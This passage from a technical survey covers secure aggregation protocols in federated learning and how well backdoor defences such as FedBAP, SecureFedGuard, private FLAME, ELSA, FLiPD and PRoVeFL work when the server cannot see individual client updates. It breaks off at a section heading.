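If C disconnects before sending its masked value, the masks it shares with A and B stay in the sum and ruin it. The protocol handles this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into $n$ pieces so that any $t$ of them reveal it and $t-1$ reveal nothing. With $t=2$, the secret is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

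A full run has five steps.

1. Each client sends two public keys, one for masking and one for encryption, and the server forwards them to the other clients. Any two clients can then compute the same secret seed, because each combines its own private key with the other's public key.
2. Each client picks a seed for its private mask. It splits this seed and its private masking key into pieces, encrypts one piece of each for every other client, and sends them through the server.
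3. Each client expands its seeds into masks as long as the update and sends the masked update.
4. The server lists the clients that responded. Each client signs the list and continues only if at least $t$ clients have signed the same one. This step is necessary only if the server may be malicious.
5. The remaining clients send the server their pieces of the private seed of every client that responded, and of the masking key of every client that dropped out. The server rebuilds the leftover masks and subtracts them.

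In step 3, client $u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v>u} G(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u} G(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its update, $b_u$ its private seed, $s_{u,v}$ the seed it shares with client $v$, and $R$ the modulus. $G$ is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short seed into a long mask. Clients therefore never have to exchange masks as long as the model.

Suppose C drops out after step 2 in the example. The server has 93 and 24, which add up to 17 after wrapping. Removing the private masks of A and B leaves 19. The server then uses the pieces of C's key to rebuild the masks 85 and 22, which add up to 7 after wrapping. Subtracting 7 leaves 12, the sum of A's and B's changes.

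The private masks protect clients that are slow to respond. Without them, the server could declare C missing, rebuild C's shared masks, and expose C's update by removing those masks from its value when it arrived. C's private mask prevents this because honest clients never reveal pieces of both secrets for the same client.

### What the protocol guarantees

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server learns nothing about clients' updates beyond what their sum implies. This holds even if the server pools its information with fewer than $t$ clients, though it then has those clients' updates and can subtract them from the sum. If fewer than $t$ clients respond, the server learns nothing about the updates.

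A malicious server could tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not, in order to collect pieces of both secrets. The signed list prevents this if

$$2t > n + n_C$$

where $n_C$ is the number of clients that collude with the server. Suppose 33 of 100 clients collude and $t=67$. Two conflicting lists would need 67 signatures each. The colluders can sign both, but each list would still need 34 honest signatures, and only 67 clients are honest. The sum always includes updates from at least 34 honest clients, and the round fails if more than 33 clients drop out.

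This guarantee depends on who is in the group. Without a trusted registry of identities, a malicious server could pose as every client except one, collect all the pieces of that client's secrets, and read its update. A registry stops the server from impersonating registered clients, but the server can still choose mostly colluding clients for a round, and a client has no obvious way to check whether the others on the list belong to independent people.

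### What the sum still reveals

In the example where C drops out, A knows that it contributed 5. When the new model shows a total change of 12, A can work out that B contributed 7. This is possible even though the protocol worked as designed, because the sum includes only two contributions.

A larger group does more to hide who contributed something than to hide what they contributed. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard, where the server may learn that someone in the group typed a particular word but not who typed it. If the word is a rare surname, it alone may be enough to identify the person.

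Gradient inversion can also work on sums. If four clients each send a FedSGD gradient from 64 images, the sum is proportional to the gradient of a single batch of 256. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 17.5% of a batch of that size without tampering with the model. A server could therefore recover some of the images without knowing whose they were. This argument does not apply directly to FedAvg, where clients take several training steps before sending an update.

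### Costs and later protocols

The protocol adds little communication. With 1,024 clients, about a million parameters and 16 bits per parameter, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The server's computation is a bigger problem, particularly when clients drop out. These are the server's times in a single-threaded prototype with 100,000 parameters:

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
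|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

For every client that drops out, the server must regenerate the mask that client shared with each remaining client. If 150 of 500 clients drop out, the server regenerates 150 × 350 = 52,500 masks, each as long as the model. FLAME's CIFAR-10 model had 27 times as many parameters as the prototype's vector, so the prototype's 143 seconds would become more than an hour on the same machine.

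*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, usually called SecAgg+, reduces the number of masks by having each client share them with only a few neighbours in a random network. According to Mehmood and colleagues, this lowers the server's communication and checking from the order of $N^2$ to $N\log N$ for $N$ clients. Bonawitz and colleagues had already considered such a change but warned that a malicious server could use its knowledge of which clients share masks to decide whom to declare missing.

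*LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding pairwise masks as a major bottleneck in both protocols. Its clients distribute coded pieces of their masks in advance, so the server can recover the sum of the remaining clients' masks in one operation instead of rebuilding each missing client's masks.

More recent protocols try to reduce the number of exchanges, since each one makes fast clients wait for slow ones. In One-Shot Private Aggregation (OPA), each client sends a single message per round and a small committee of clients helps the server remove the total mask, but this requires heavier cryptography. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) describes another one-message protocol, in which the amount of data each client sends does not grow with the number of clients. However, the protocol expands that data about twelvefold, and its tests included no dropouts.

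In DisAgg, each client splits its update into secret shares and sends one, encrypted, to each committee member. The members add the shares they receive and send only the totals to the server, which reconstructs the sum. Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg is 4.6 times as fast as OPA with 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters. Using a timing model, they project that it would be 25 times as fast with a million of each. DisAgg assumes an honest-but-curious server. This assumption matters because the server picks the committee, and a committee with too many colluding members could reconstruct individual updates.

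*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) studies the minimum communication that secure aggregation needs when users drop out. Its scheme adjusts to the actual dropouts and, for almost all feasible dropout levels, removes the leftover masks with the least possible communication.

### What disappears with the individual updates

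None of these savings prevents a client from submitting a false input. If C enters 48 instead of 3, the server obtains 60 instead of 15, and C's masked value looks as random as before. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client could double its real values without obvious signs. They considered proofs that an input lies in the right range, but in 2017 a single such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

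*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) observes that secure aggregation makes a backdoor attack easier, partly because the server cannot trace an anomalous update to a participant. This is especially damaging for adaptive defences, because a server that cannot connect an update with a client cannot build a trust score or calculate the median length or the distances from which FLAME derives its settings.

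The term "secure aggregation" can be confusing because *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses it to mean discarding malicious updates, which is nearly the opposite of hiding updates.

The server can still measure the length of the sum and shrink it, but this is a poor substitute for clipping each update. Suppose the honest clients' updates add up to a change of length 1, and a scaled malicious update adds a change of length 10 at right angles to it. If the server shrinks the sum to length 1, the attacker still moves the model by about 0.995, while the honest clients' contribution falls to about 0.1. Clipping each update would have reduced the attacker's contribution and left the honest ones unchanged.

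Robust learning rate, which reverses a change when clients disagree too much about its direction, can also run on sums. Clients would submit their updates to one secure sum and the signs of their changes, +1 or −1, to another. However, a malicious client could submit 20 as its "sign" and outvote the others. The server would also learn more than it needs, because adding sign votes securely discloses the exact tally as well as which side won (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026, *TIERSECAGG*). If ten clients produce a tally of +10, for example, the server knows how all of them voted.

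Robust learning rate is also a weak defence. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10, where a fixed-patch backdoor still succeeded 70% of the time on average and an A3FL backdoor 98% of the time.

### Client votes on the new model

Clients can test the new model even when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. In BaFFLe, a defence from 2020, the server sends each new model to a random set of clients, who test it on their own data. They compare its errors in each class with those of earlier accepted models and vote on whether the change looks suspicious. If enough of them object, the server returns to the previous model. The server needs only the vote count, so the votes can also go through a secure sum.

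This gives the server access to far more varied test data than it could hold, but few voters have images that contain the trigger. A voter with ordinary stop signs sees nothing wrong with a model that fails only on stickered ones. Voters have a better chance of detecting a backdoor with a natural trigger. For example, if the backdoor makes the model label green cars as frogs, clients with photographs of green cars may notice.

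It then becomes difficult to set the number of votes needed to reject a model. Suppose two of ten voters have green cars in their data and two others are malicious. If two votes are enough, the malicious voters can reject every honest model. If three are needed, the two voters who can detect the backdoor are too few to reject the model containing it.

Rejecting a round by vote also discards the honest clients' updates, so voting is more practical when attackers are rare. In the main test of Dao and colleagues, about two thirds of rounds would contain at least one malicious client, so even a perfect vote would discard most of the training.

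### Changes to local training

Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes client-side defences as a way to protect the model when clients cannot assume the server is trustworthy. In FedBAP, a recent example, Yan and colleagues observe that a backdoored model relies too heavily on the trigger, so they have clients train the model to ignore patterns like it. Clients begin this after an initial period of ordinary training.

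1. Each client searches for the smallest region of an image where a pattern can make the current model choose a particular class. In a backdoored model, this region should be where the trigger goes.
2. The server averages the clients' regions pixel by pixel, and keeps the pixels with an average of at least 0.5.
3. Each client designs a pattern for that region that disturbs the model's internal activity as much as possible.
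4. In every later round, clients add the pattern to some of their images and train the model to give the correct label anyway.
5. Clients report their loss on these images. If the average loss falls, the model is adapting and the exercise is losing its effect, so the server increases its strength.

FedBAP needs only sums, because the server uses only averages of the regions, losses and updates. But Yan and colleagues assume an honest server and do not test the method with secure aggregation.

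The experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and started the defence in round 100. The table gives average attack success over the last 20 rounds. FLIP is an earlier defence that also trains clients on reconstructed triggers. The LP attack concentrates the backdoor in the layers it depends on most.

| Defence | Fixed patch | LP | A3FL | Accuracy under fixed patch |
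|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100% | 85.8% |
| FLAME | 93.4% | 95.6% | 100% | 78.0% |
| FLIP | 4.4% | 8.6% | 100% | 86.0% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 90.0% |

The result against A3FL is impressive because every other defence except Krum failed almost completely, and Krum's accuracy was only 45%. However, the "non-IID" data in these tests were nearly IID, at 0.9 on the paper's scale, where 1 means IID. Attack success also stayed low at 0.5, but that test included only the fixed-patch attack.

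Almost all of the protection comes from adjusting the strength. Without that adjustment, the fixed-patch attack succeeded 97.3% of the time. Replacing the designed pattern with a random one raised attack success only from 1.6% to 2.3%, although Yan and colleagues describe every component as essential. They attribute the gain in accuracy to more robust features, but accuracy was 88.6% even in a version that failed to stop the backdoor. The extra training that clients do under FedBAP may therefore explain much of the gain.

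The step size of the strength adjustment needs tuning, but an operator would not know which attack to expect. When 40% of clients were malicious and used A3FL, the backdoor returned if the step size was below 3, and accuracy dropped noticeably at 4. Yan and colleagues used a step size of 1 in their main tests. In tests with more attackers, they used 1.5 against LP and 3 against A3FL.

An attacker who knows the defence could evade it in other ways. Clients look for the region only once, so a malicious client could wait until the search is over and place its trigger elsewhere. A trigger that is spread across the whole image, or that is a natural feature, may not fit into a small region. Secure aggregation would add another weakness, because the server would see only the sum of the clients' entries and could not reject an impossible one. If nine clients mark a pixel with 1 and a malicious client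 enters −5, the average is 0.4 and the pixel is dropped from the region.

### Repairing the model and checking its inputs

The server can also apply defences to the finished model, which it sees in full. Dao and colleagues list methods such as Fine-Pruning that a server with clean data can borrow from centralised machine learning. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then trains the model a little further. These methods work with any aggregation protocol that gives the server a readable result.

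Under secure aggregation, repair has to work without the filter that should accompany it, and Fenaux and colleagues found that a single malicious client could defeat repair when no filter was used.

Some protocols would also prevent the server from making repairs. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) adds a layer to the Bonawitz protocol that hides the new model from the server and lets clients check that the server computed it correctly. The clients would then have to make any repairs themselves. EIFL assumes that clients follow the protocol, so it provides no defence against clients that plant backdoors.

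A defence can also leave the backdoor in place and refuse to act on triggered inputs. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) presents one for systems that add up updates under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The defence looks for neurons that are nearly dormant on clean inputs but become highly active when the trigger appears. It uses a small clean dataset to establish the normal level of activity for each class. When an input pushes these neurons above a threshold, the system rejects the model's prediction.

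Mastour and colleagues report that the method detected every poisoned image in a model with 90% main-task accuracy and 99% attack success. That detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that rejected every image would also catch all the poisoned ones. The method also assumes that the trigger activates neurons that ordinary images leave inactive. IBA's triggers exploit features that the model already uses, so they may depend less on such neurons. The model also remains backdoored, so everyone who receives it has to run the check.

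### SecureFedGuard and the cost of sketches

Chen, Li and Gong (2026), in *SecureFedGuard*, present their defence as compatible with secure aggregation, but the server needs more than the sum. Each client sends two unencrypted summaries, called sketches, before it submits its masked update. One summarises the update and the other the gradients that produced it. Each sketch contains 512 numbers by default, and each of these is a random combination of all the parameters:

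$$f_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,R\,\Delta_i, \qquad R \in \{-1,+1\}^{m\times d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $m = 512$. In ordinary training, the update equals the sum of the gradients times the negative learning rate, so the two sketches should be related by the same factor. The server gives less weight to clients whose sketches do not fit this relation, or whose sketches repeatedly fall outside the main pattern of variation. It then sends each client a multiplier, which the client applies to its update before masking it.

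The sketches approximately preserve the lengths of updates and the angles between them, so the server learns how large each client's update is and which clients' updates are similar. It generally cannot reconstruct millions of parameters from 512 numbers, but it can test a guess about a client's data by calculating the sketch that data would produce and comparing it with the client's sketch. Chen, Li and Gong acknowledge that sketches leak coarse information and treat stronger protection as a separate problem.

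Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 3.7% with SecureFedGuard, 6.9% with AlignIns and 96.8% with plain averaging. These tests selected 100 of 2,000 clients per round, a fifth of them malicious. Accuracy with SecureFedGuard was 82.1%, half a percentage point below plain averaging. But the full method trims individual parameters and shrinks only the suspicious part of each update, neither of which is possible when updates are hidden. The secure-aggregation version can only change a client's overall weight, and the paper gives no separate results for it.

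That version also relies on malicious clients to cooperate. The server can check that a sketch matches an update only if it can see the update. Otherwise, a malicious client can send an innocent sketch, submit a different update and ignore its multiplier. Chen, Li and Gong tested attackers who forged the gradient sketch to match, though only in an attack on general accuracy. The forgery made the matching check useless. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.0% when the check was the only defence and 74.6% with the full method. The full method's extra protection came from the parts that work best when the server can see the updates.

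### Comparing the sums of small groups

A server can recover some of the lost evidence by dividing clients into groups, running secure aggregation in each, and looking for unusual group sums. Aggregation also takes less work this way because there are fewer pairs of clients. Splitting 500 clients into 50 groups of ten reduces the number of pairs from 124,750 to 2,250.

Smaller groups make a malicious update easier to see. Suppose honest updates vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction, and a malicious one lies at a distance $\delta$ from their average. In a group of $g$ clients, it shifts the group average by $\delta/g$, while honest group averages vary by $\sigma/\sqrt{g}$. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

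$$\frac{\delta/g}{\sigma/\sqrt{g}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{g}}$$

The table illustrates this for a large population in which 10% of clients are malicious and each malicious update is six standard deviations from the honest average. The last column gives the number of other members that would have to collude with the server to expose a client's update.

| Clients per group | Groups with no malicious client | Shift caused by one malicious client | Colluders needed |
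|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6.0 standard deviations | 0 |
| 5 | 59% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.9 | 9 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.3 | 19 |

With groups of seven or more clients, most groups contain a malicious client, so a median of the group averages no longer has an honest majority. Median-of-means, which takes such a median, failed against the attack of Fenaux and colleagues.

*SAFELearning* (2021) proposes placing clients in random groups whose membership they do not know, which makes it harder for attackers to coordinate within a group. The server sees only part of each group's summed parameters, to limit what it learns about the members.

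Changing the groups over time helps the server locate attackers. A malicious client is always in a poisoned group, but in groups of five, an honest client shares a group with a malicious one only about 34% of the time. After five random regroupings, only about 0.5% of honest clients would have been in a poisoned group every time. This assumes that the server identifies poisoned groups perfectly and that attackers poison every round.

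But overlapping groups can also expose honest clients. In the earlier example, A and B sum to 12, A and C to 8, and B and C to 10. The server can add the first two sums, subtract the third and halve the result to get A's change, which is 5. This calculation is no longer exact if the server regroups clients only between rounds, because their updates will have changed. If it regroups the same updates within a round, it may be able to calculate every one of them.

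Small groups also tolerate few dropouts. To withstand a malicious server that colludes with one member, a group of five needs a threshold of four, so it can lose only one client. If each client has a 30% chance of dropping out, about 47% of such groups will fail to produce a sum.

Some systems cluster devices for practical reasons, such as when a factory's devices report to a local server. Joo and colleagues note that running secure aggregation separately in each cluster exposes the cluster's result to the central server, and that a dishonest local server can invent the result it reports. Their protocol hides each cluster's result from the central server, which protects privacy but prevents a defence from comparing the clusters' sums.

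## Filtering updates that no server can read

A single server that receives only the sum of the updates cannot filter them individually, but two servers can do so together without either one reading an update. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers then run the filter by calculating on their parts and exchanging messages. This is a form of secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from inputs that none of them can read. Filters can also run on updates under homomorphic encryption. In principle, both approaches can run any filter, but the resources they need depend heavily on which operations the filter uses.

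### Cheap and costly operations

Suppose a client wants to change a parameter by 5, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. It sends a random number, 93, to the first server and 12 to the second. The shares add up to 105, which wraps to 5, but either share alone is consistent with any value.

The servers can add hidden values with almost no computation and without exchanging messages. If a second client shares a change of 7 as 40 and 67, the first server adds its two shares to get 33 and the second gets 79. These add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of the two changes. The servers can also multiply a hidden value by a known number without exchanging messages.

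Multiplying two hidden values, $x$ and $y$, does require messages. The servers prepare by generating shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product $c$. They then reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$, which look random, and calculate

$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

Each server can compute its share of every term on the right, because no term multiplies two hidden values. With $x=5$, $y=7$, $a=2$ and $b=3$, the terms are 6, 9, 8 and 12, which add up to 35. The servers can do the preparation before the updates arrive, but it is usually most of the total work.

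Comparisons are harder because the shares 93 and 12 don't show that the hidden value is small. The servers have to convert them into shares of individual bits and work through the bits. Sorting takes many comparisons. Clustering also involves choices that depend on earlier comparisons, and following only one branch would reveal the answer, so the servers have to compute the alternatives and secretly select the right one.

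Filters that compare whole updates suit private computation better, because comparing hidden values takes more computation than multiplying them. Krum and FLAME multiply millions of parameters but then compare only one distance for each pair of clients, whereas median and trimmed mean sort the clients' values separately for every parameter. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, earlier private systems chose whole-update filters for this reason.

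With homomorphic encryption, too, some operations take more computation than others. The Paillier scheme can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply two encrypted numbers, but comparing them takes many additions and multiplications.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair of updates from 100 clients takes 4,950 comparisons. Each comparison takes one multiplication per parameter, so a model with one million parameters needs 4.95 billion multiplications per round on values the server cannot read.

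The servers can reduce the number of multiplications by compressing the updates first. They compute each number in a compressed update by giving every parameter a random plus or minus sign and adding up the results. Both servers use the same signs, so each can work on its own shares without sending messages. Compressing a million parameters 10,000-fold leaves 100 numbers per client and reduces the multiplications to 495,000. The compression takes about 10 billion additions on each server, but these are fast.

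In SecureFedGuard, clients compute their own sketches of this kind, so they can send false ones. Here the servers prevent this by computing the sketches from the same shares that they later add to the model.

Compression distorts distances more when it keeps fewer numbers. If it keeps $k$ numbers, the error in a squared distance has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/k}$.

| Numbers kept per client | Multiplications for 100 clients | Typical error in squared distance |
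|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.95 billion | None |
| 3,071 | 15.2 million | 2.6% |
| 100 | 495,000 | 14% |

The middle row follows the rule in *Practical Framework*, which presents a method called ABBR. For $n$ clients, ABBR keeps at least

$$k \ge \frac{4+2\eta}{\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3}\ln n$$

numbers, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in squared distance and $\eta$ controls how often a larger error may occur. The tests used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, which gives 3,071 numbers for 100 clients. At that setting, a model with a million parameters shrinks about 326-fold. The guarantee applies to each pair separately and would still allow about ten of the 4,950 pairs to exceed the 10% margin. A 10,000-fold compression of this model would therefore save far more work than ABBR's own rule permits.

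### Private FLAME with and without compression

In the private version of FLAME, two honest-but-curious servers that must not collude jointly run the clustering and clipping on their shares of the updates. The ABBR paper implements this version and compares it with a compressed one. The table's figures are totals for a single round, covering both the preparation and the work the servers do once updates arrive.

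| Model and clients | Private FLAME | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| 266,000 parameters, 32 clients | 502 s, 406 GB | 22 s, 3.6 GB |
| 2.8 million parameters, 32 clients | 3,995 s, 4,277 GB | 48 s, 3.6 GB |
| 11 million parameters, 32 clients | 14,840 s, 17,217 GB | 133 s, 3.7 GB |
| 11 million parameters, 128 clients | Unfinished after 30,000 s | 961 s, 78 GB |

The reported times are probably too optimistic for a real system. Both servers ran as processes on one machine, with a stated connection speed of 812 megabits per second. The reported time is about four hours, but transferring 17,217 GB at that speed would take about 47 hours, or 24 if the traffic split evenly between the two directions. Servers that are supposed not to collude should belong to separate organisations, so the network between them matters. Compression helps most by reducing the traffic on that network.

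Compression had little effect on protection in the reported tests, which ran the filters on readable updates to save time. Across four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME kept attack success at or below 4.0% with and without compression. With no attack, compression reduced accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4%. Keeping 3,084 numbers per client instead of 1,599 raised it to 76.9%.

### What compression can miss

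If a malicious update lies only slightly further from the honest group than an honest one, a small error can reverse their order. The filter then accepts the malicious update and rejects the honest one. To limit the damage, ABBR clips more harshly than FLAME. It shrinks any accepted update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update. If the lengths are 0.4, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, an update of length 1.2 shrinks to 0.4, while one of length 1.1 doesn't change.

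This clipping explains why FoolsGold, a filter based on the similarity between clients, allowed 92.0% attack success on CIFAR-10 by itself but 2.7% within ABBR. Both versions accepted every malicious update, so the improvement came from shrinking them. But the harsh bound depends on the shortest update from any client, including clients the filter rejects. A malicious client could therefore send an update of almost zero length and shrink every accepted update longer than the median to almost nothing.

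Some changes to an update also leave its compressed version the same, because many different updates of a million parameters compress to the same 100 numbers. An attacker who knew the random signs in advance could make a large change of this kind. ABBR's servers prevent this by agreeing on new signs each round after the updates arrive, as long as clients cannot predict the signs.

ABBR's developers tested two adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew all the honest updates, but both attacks aimed to reduce accuracy. FLAME held accuracy at about 81% on CIFAR-10 with and without compression. These tests leave open whether FLAME with compression can stop adaptive backdoors, which had already defeated ordinary FLAME in tests by Fenaux and colleagues.

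### Comparing clients with one reference

A filter can avoid pairwise comparisons by comparing each client's update with one trusted reference, as FLTrust does. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) built a private version with two honest-but-curious servers that do not collude. Each client adds a random mask $r$ to its update $g$ and sends $g+r$ to the first server. The second server holds the clean reference data and can generate $r$ from a seed the client shared with it.

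Both servers know the reference update, so they can find its product with $g$ without encryption. The first server multiplies the reference by $g+r$, the second multiplies it by $r$, and the difference between the results is the product they need. The length of $g$ is harder to find because it requires multiplying hidden values together:

$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert g+r\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,(g+r)\cdot r$$

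Each of the first two terms uses only values that one server already holds. For the last term, the second server encrypts $r$ with Paillier and sends it to the first server, which multiplies each encrypted number by the matching part of $g+r$ and adds up the results. The second server decrypts only the total. If $g$ is a single number, 3, and the mask is 40, the terms are 1,849, 1,600 and −3,440, which add up to 9.

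Compression affects only this length calculation, which may be why accuracy under attack stayed stable even when Qin and colleagues compressed every model 10,000-fold, leaving their smallest model with 27 numbers. The result is weak support for compressing updates that far before a pairwise filter, where errors would affect every comparison. Their main tests used 10,000-fold compression only for a model with 11.2 million parameters, which kept about 1,120 numbers.

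Errors in length still matter, because a client's weight depends on the inverse square of its update's estimated length. Underestimating the length by 20% would increase the weight by roughly half. The scheme also chooses its compression once, before training, so that the second server can encrypt the masks in advance. If a server revealed this choice to a malicious client, the client could make a long update look short in every round.

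Compression made the scheme 25 to 35 times as fast as the uncompressed version and reduced traffic between the servers about 17-fold. However, the reported settings appear to correspond to a 512-bit Paillier key. Researchers factored a number of that length in 1999, and current practice is to use at least 2,048 bits. Secure keys would make every encrypted operation considerably slower.

The second server learns the length of each client's update and its similarity to the reference, so the scheme hides less than a fully private filter. Qin and colleagues tested it with up to 40% malicious clients, but only against attacks on accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, a single-trigger attack succeeded every time against FLTrust, so FLTrust offers little reassurance about backdoors.

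### ELSA and private norm checks

A private system can also check each update separately. ELSA (Rathee, Shen, Wagh and Popa, 2023) uses two servers to enforce a limit on the length of hidden updates. In such a check, the servers square every parameter in an update, add up the squares and compare the total with the square of the limit. For 100 clients and a million parameters, this takes 100 million multiplications and 100 comparisons. A pairwise filter needs about 50 times as many multiplications.

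ELSA makes a weaker trust assumption than private FLAME. It keeps honest clients' updates private even if one server breaks the protocol and colludes with malicious clients, as long as the other server is honest. But clients cannot verify that the servers computed the new model correctly.

Two later papers that compare ELSA with their own methods give different figures for its traffic. For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.28 GB per server, while *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) reports 9 GB between the servers. Doubling the first figure to count both servers still gives less than a third of the second. Both papers report that each client sends 51.6 MB, over a hundred times the size of its update. Kasyap and colleagues also measured ELSA's computation time, which was 7.1 seconds per client and 3.8 seconds per server.

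The greater problem is that a norm limit is a weak defence against backdoors, even when the servers enforce it privately. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, a single malicious client defeated norm clipping. Kasyap and colleagues add that ELSA and similar systems do not adjust their limits to the current round's updates. A median limit like FLAME's would adjust, but the servers would have to compare clients' updates with one another.

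### FLiPD: a hidden filter with hidden decisions

FLiPD tries to make a pairwise filter cheap by counting differing bits instead of multiplying parameters. A round has five main steps.

1. Each client sends a short random seed to the first server and its update to the second. It masks the update with a long random string generated from the seed.
2. The servers count the bits on which each pair of clients differs, known as the Hamming distance, and add up each client's distances to all the others.
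3. They accept clients whose totals lie within two standard deviations of the mean.
4. They add up the accepted updates. The accept and reject decisions stay divided between the servers, so neither learns which clients passed, or how many.
5. Each server adds random noise to the result, and the clients combine the servers' shares to obtain the new model.

A client sends almost exactly as much data as it would without protection, about 0.4 MB for 100,000 parameters. The servers must follow the protocol and not collude with each other, but Chandran and colleagues claim that privacy holds even if one server colludes with most of the clients.

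The traffic between the servers is less certain. Chandran and colleagues calculate a total of 7.0 GB for 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, of which 6.8 GB comes from the filter. Comparing bits creates no traffic, but counting the differences does, because the servers must convert each result into a shared number. The paper states that the filter's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, yet the total only doubles between 50 and 100 clients. One sentence in the paper describes the same figures as traffic per server and per client, which would resolve the contradiction. But the total for 100 clients would then be at least 700 GB, and FLiPD might no longer use less traffic than the systems it is compared with. The paper reports no running times.

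The number of differing bits is also a poor measure of how far apart two values are. In four-bit binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so they differ in every bit, while 0 and 8 differ in only one.

The acceptance rule has a further weakness. If a fraction $p$ of clients all have the same total distance, that total can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. For $p = 0.2$, this is exactly 2. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and have equal totals, the rule therefore accepts all of them, no matter how extreme their updates are. Chandran and colleagues tested FLiPD with exactly this share of malicious clients.

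FLiPD's results are consistent with a weak filter. In tests of four attacks on two datasets, accuracy was lower with FLiPD than with plain averaging in six of the eight cases. In one label-flipping attack, in which malicious clients train on wrong labels, accuracy on MNIST was 68.8% with FLiPD, 77.2% with plain averaging and 83.6% with FLAME. The added noise may explain part of the loss. The paper calls these "backdoor attacks" but reports only accuracy, so it provides no evidence about whether FLiPD stops hidden triggers.

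The amount of noise is also hard to justify. Chandran and colleagues base it on the fact that Hamming distance equals numerical distance for single-bit inputs, but their clients send 32-bit parameters. The stated privacy limit therefore does not follow for real updates.

### Testing hidden updates on other clients' data

Distance filters evaluate an update by how closely it resembles others. SLVR (2025) instead tests updates on other clients' private data, using MPC to hide both the updates and the data. This gives the servers varied test data without having to collect it, but running a model on hidden inputs takes a lot of computation because every ReLU neuron requires a comparison. If a network computes 100,000 ReLU outputs for each image, testing each of 100 updates on one image takes 10 million comparisons in total.

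Such a test could catch updates that ruin accuracy. Like BaFFLe's voting clients, it would have difficulty detecting backdoors, because the test data would rarely contain the trigger. Malicious clients could also supply mislabelled examples to make honest updates look harmful.

### PRoVeFL: selecting on masked values

Kasyap and colleagues designed PRoVeFL to avoid comparisons on encrypted values. Its servers multiply all the numbers they need to compare by the same secret number, then decrypt the results and compare them.

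1. Each server creates one piece of a secret key. The matching public pieces form a group key, which clients use for encryption. Decryption requires every server's secret piece.
2. Each server picks a random number and publishes it in encrypted form. These add up to an encrypted multiplier $r$, which nobody knows.
3. Each client divides its update into slices, one for each server, and multiplies them by the encrypted $r$. This gives an encryption of $r \cdot u$, where $u$ is the update.
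4. The servers compute whatever the filter needs. For Krum, this is the squared difference between each pair of clients in every parameter.
5. They decrypt the results together and check one another's work against commitments, which are values that clients publish to fix what they sent.
6. They sort the decrypted values and choose which updates to accept.

If the squared distances are 2, 3 and 10 and $r$ is 7, the servers see them multiplied by $r^2 = 49$, as 98, 147 and 490. The order is the same, so the servers can select the smallest by ordinary sorting. Kasyap and colleagues implemented Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust, and described how to add others, including FLAME.

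They compared PRoVeFL's speed with that of ELSA and Prio, an earlier system that computes private statistics and checks clients' inputs. The table gives their results for 100 clients and 500,000 parameters.

| System | Time per client | Time per server | Data sent per client | Data sent per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 67.7 s | 218.4 s | 262 MB | 0.005 MB |
| ELSA | 23.2 s | 17.3 s | 258 MB | 6,400 MB |
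| PRoVeFL | 0.73 s | 1.79 s | 20 MB | 10 MB |

PRoVeFL's servers were about 120 times as fast as Prio's and ten times as fast as ELSA's. However, this test limited only the size of each parameter, which is even weaker than limiting the update's length. A million parameters of 0.01 each would pass a limit of 0.01, although the update's length would be 10.

More useful filters require much more communication. With 100 clients and only 100,000 parameters, Krum used 13 GB, trimmed mean 2.3 GB and FLTrust 0.26 GB. Kasyap and colleagues acknowledge that Krum causes prohibitive delays in large deployments. They also state that the computation needed to check the servers' work does not depend on the number of clients, but for Krum the procedure repeats the check for every pair of clients. This example would therefore need 495 million pairings, a slow cryptographic operation.

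### What a common factor reveals

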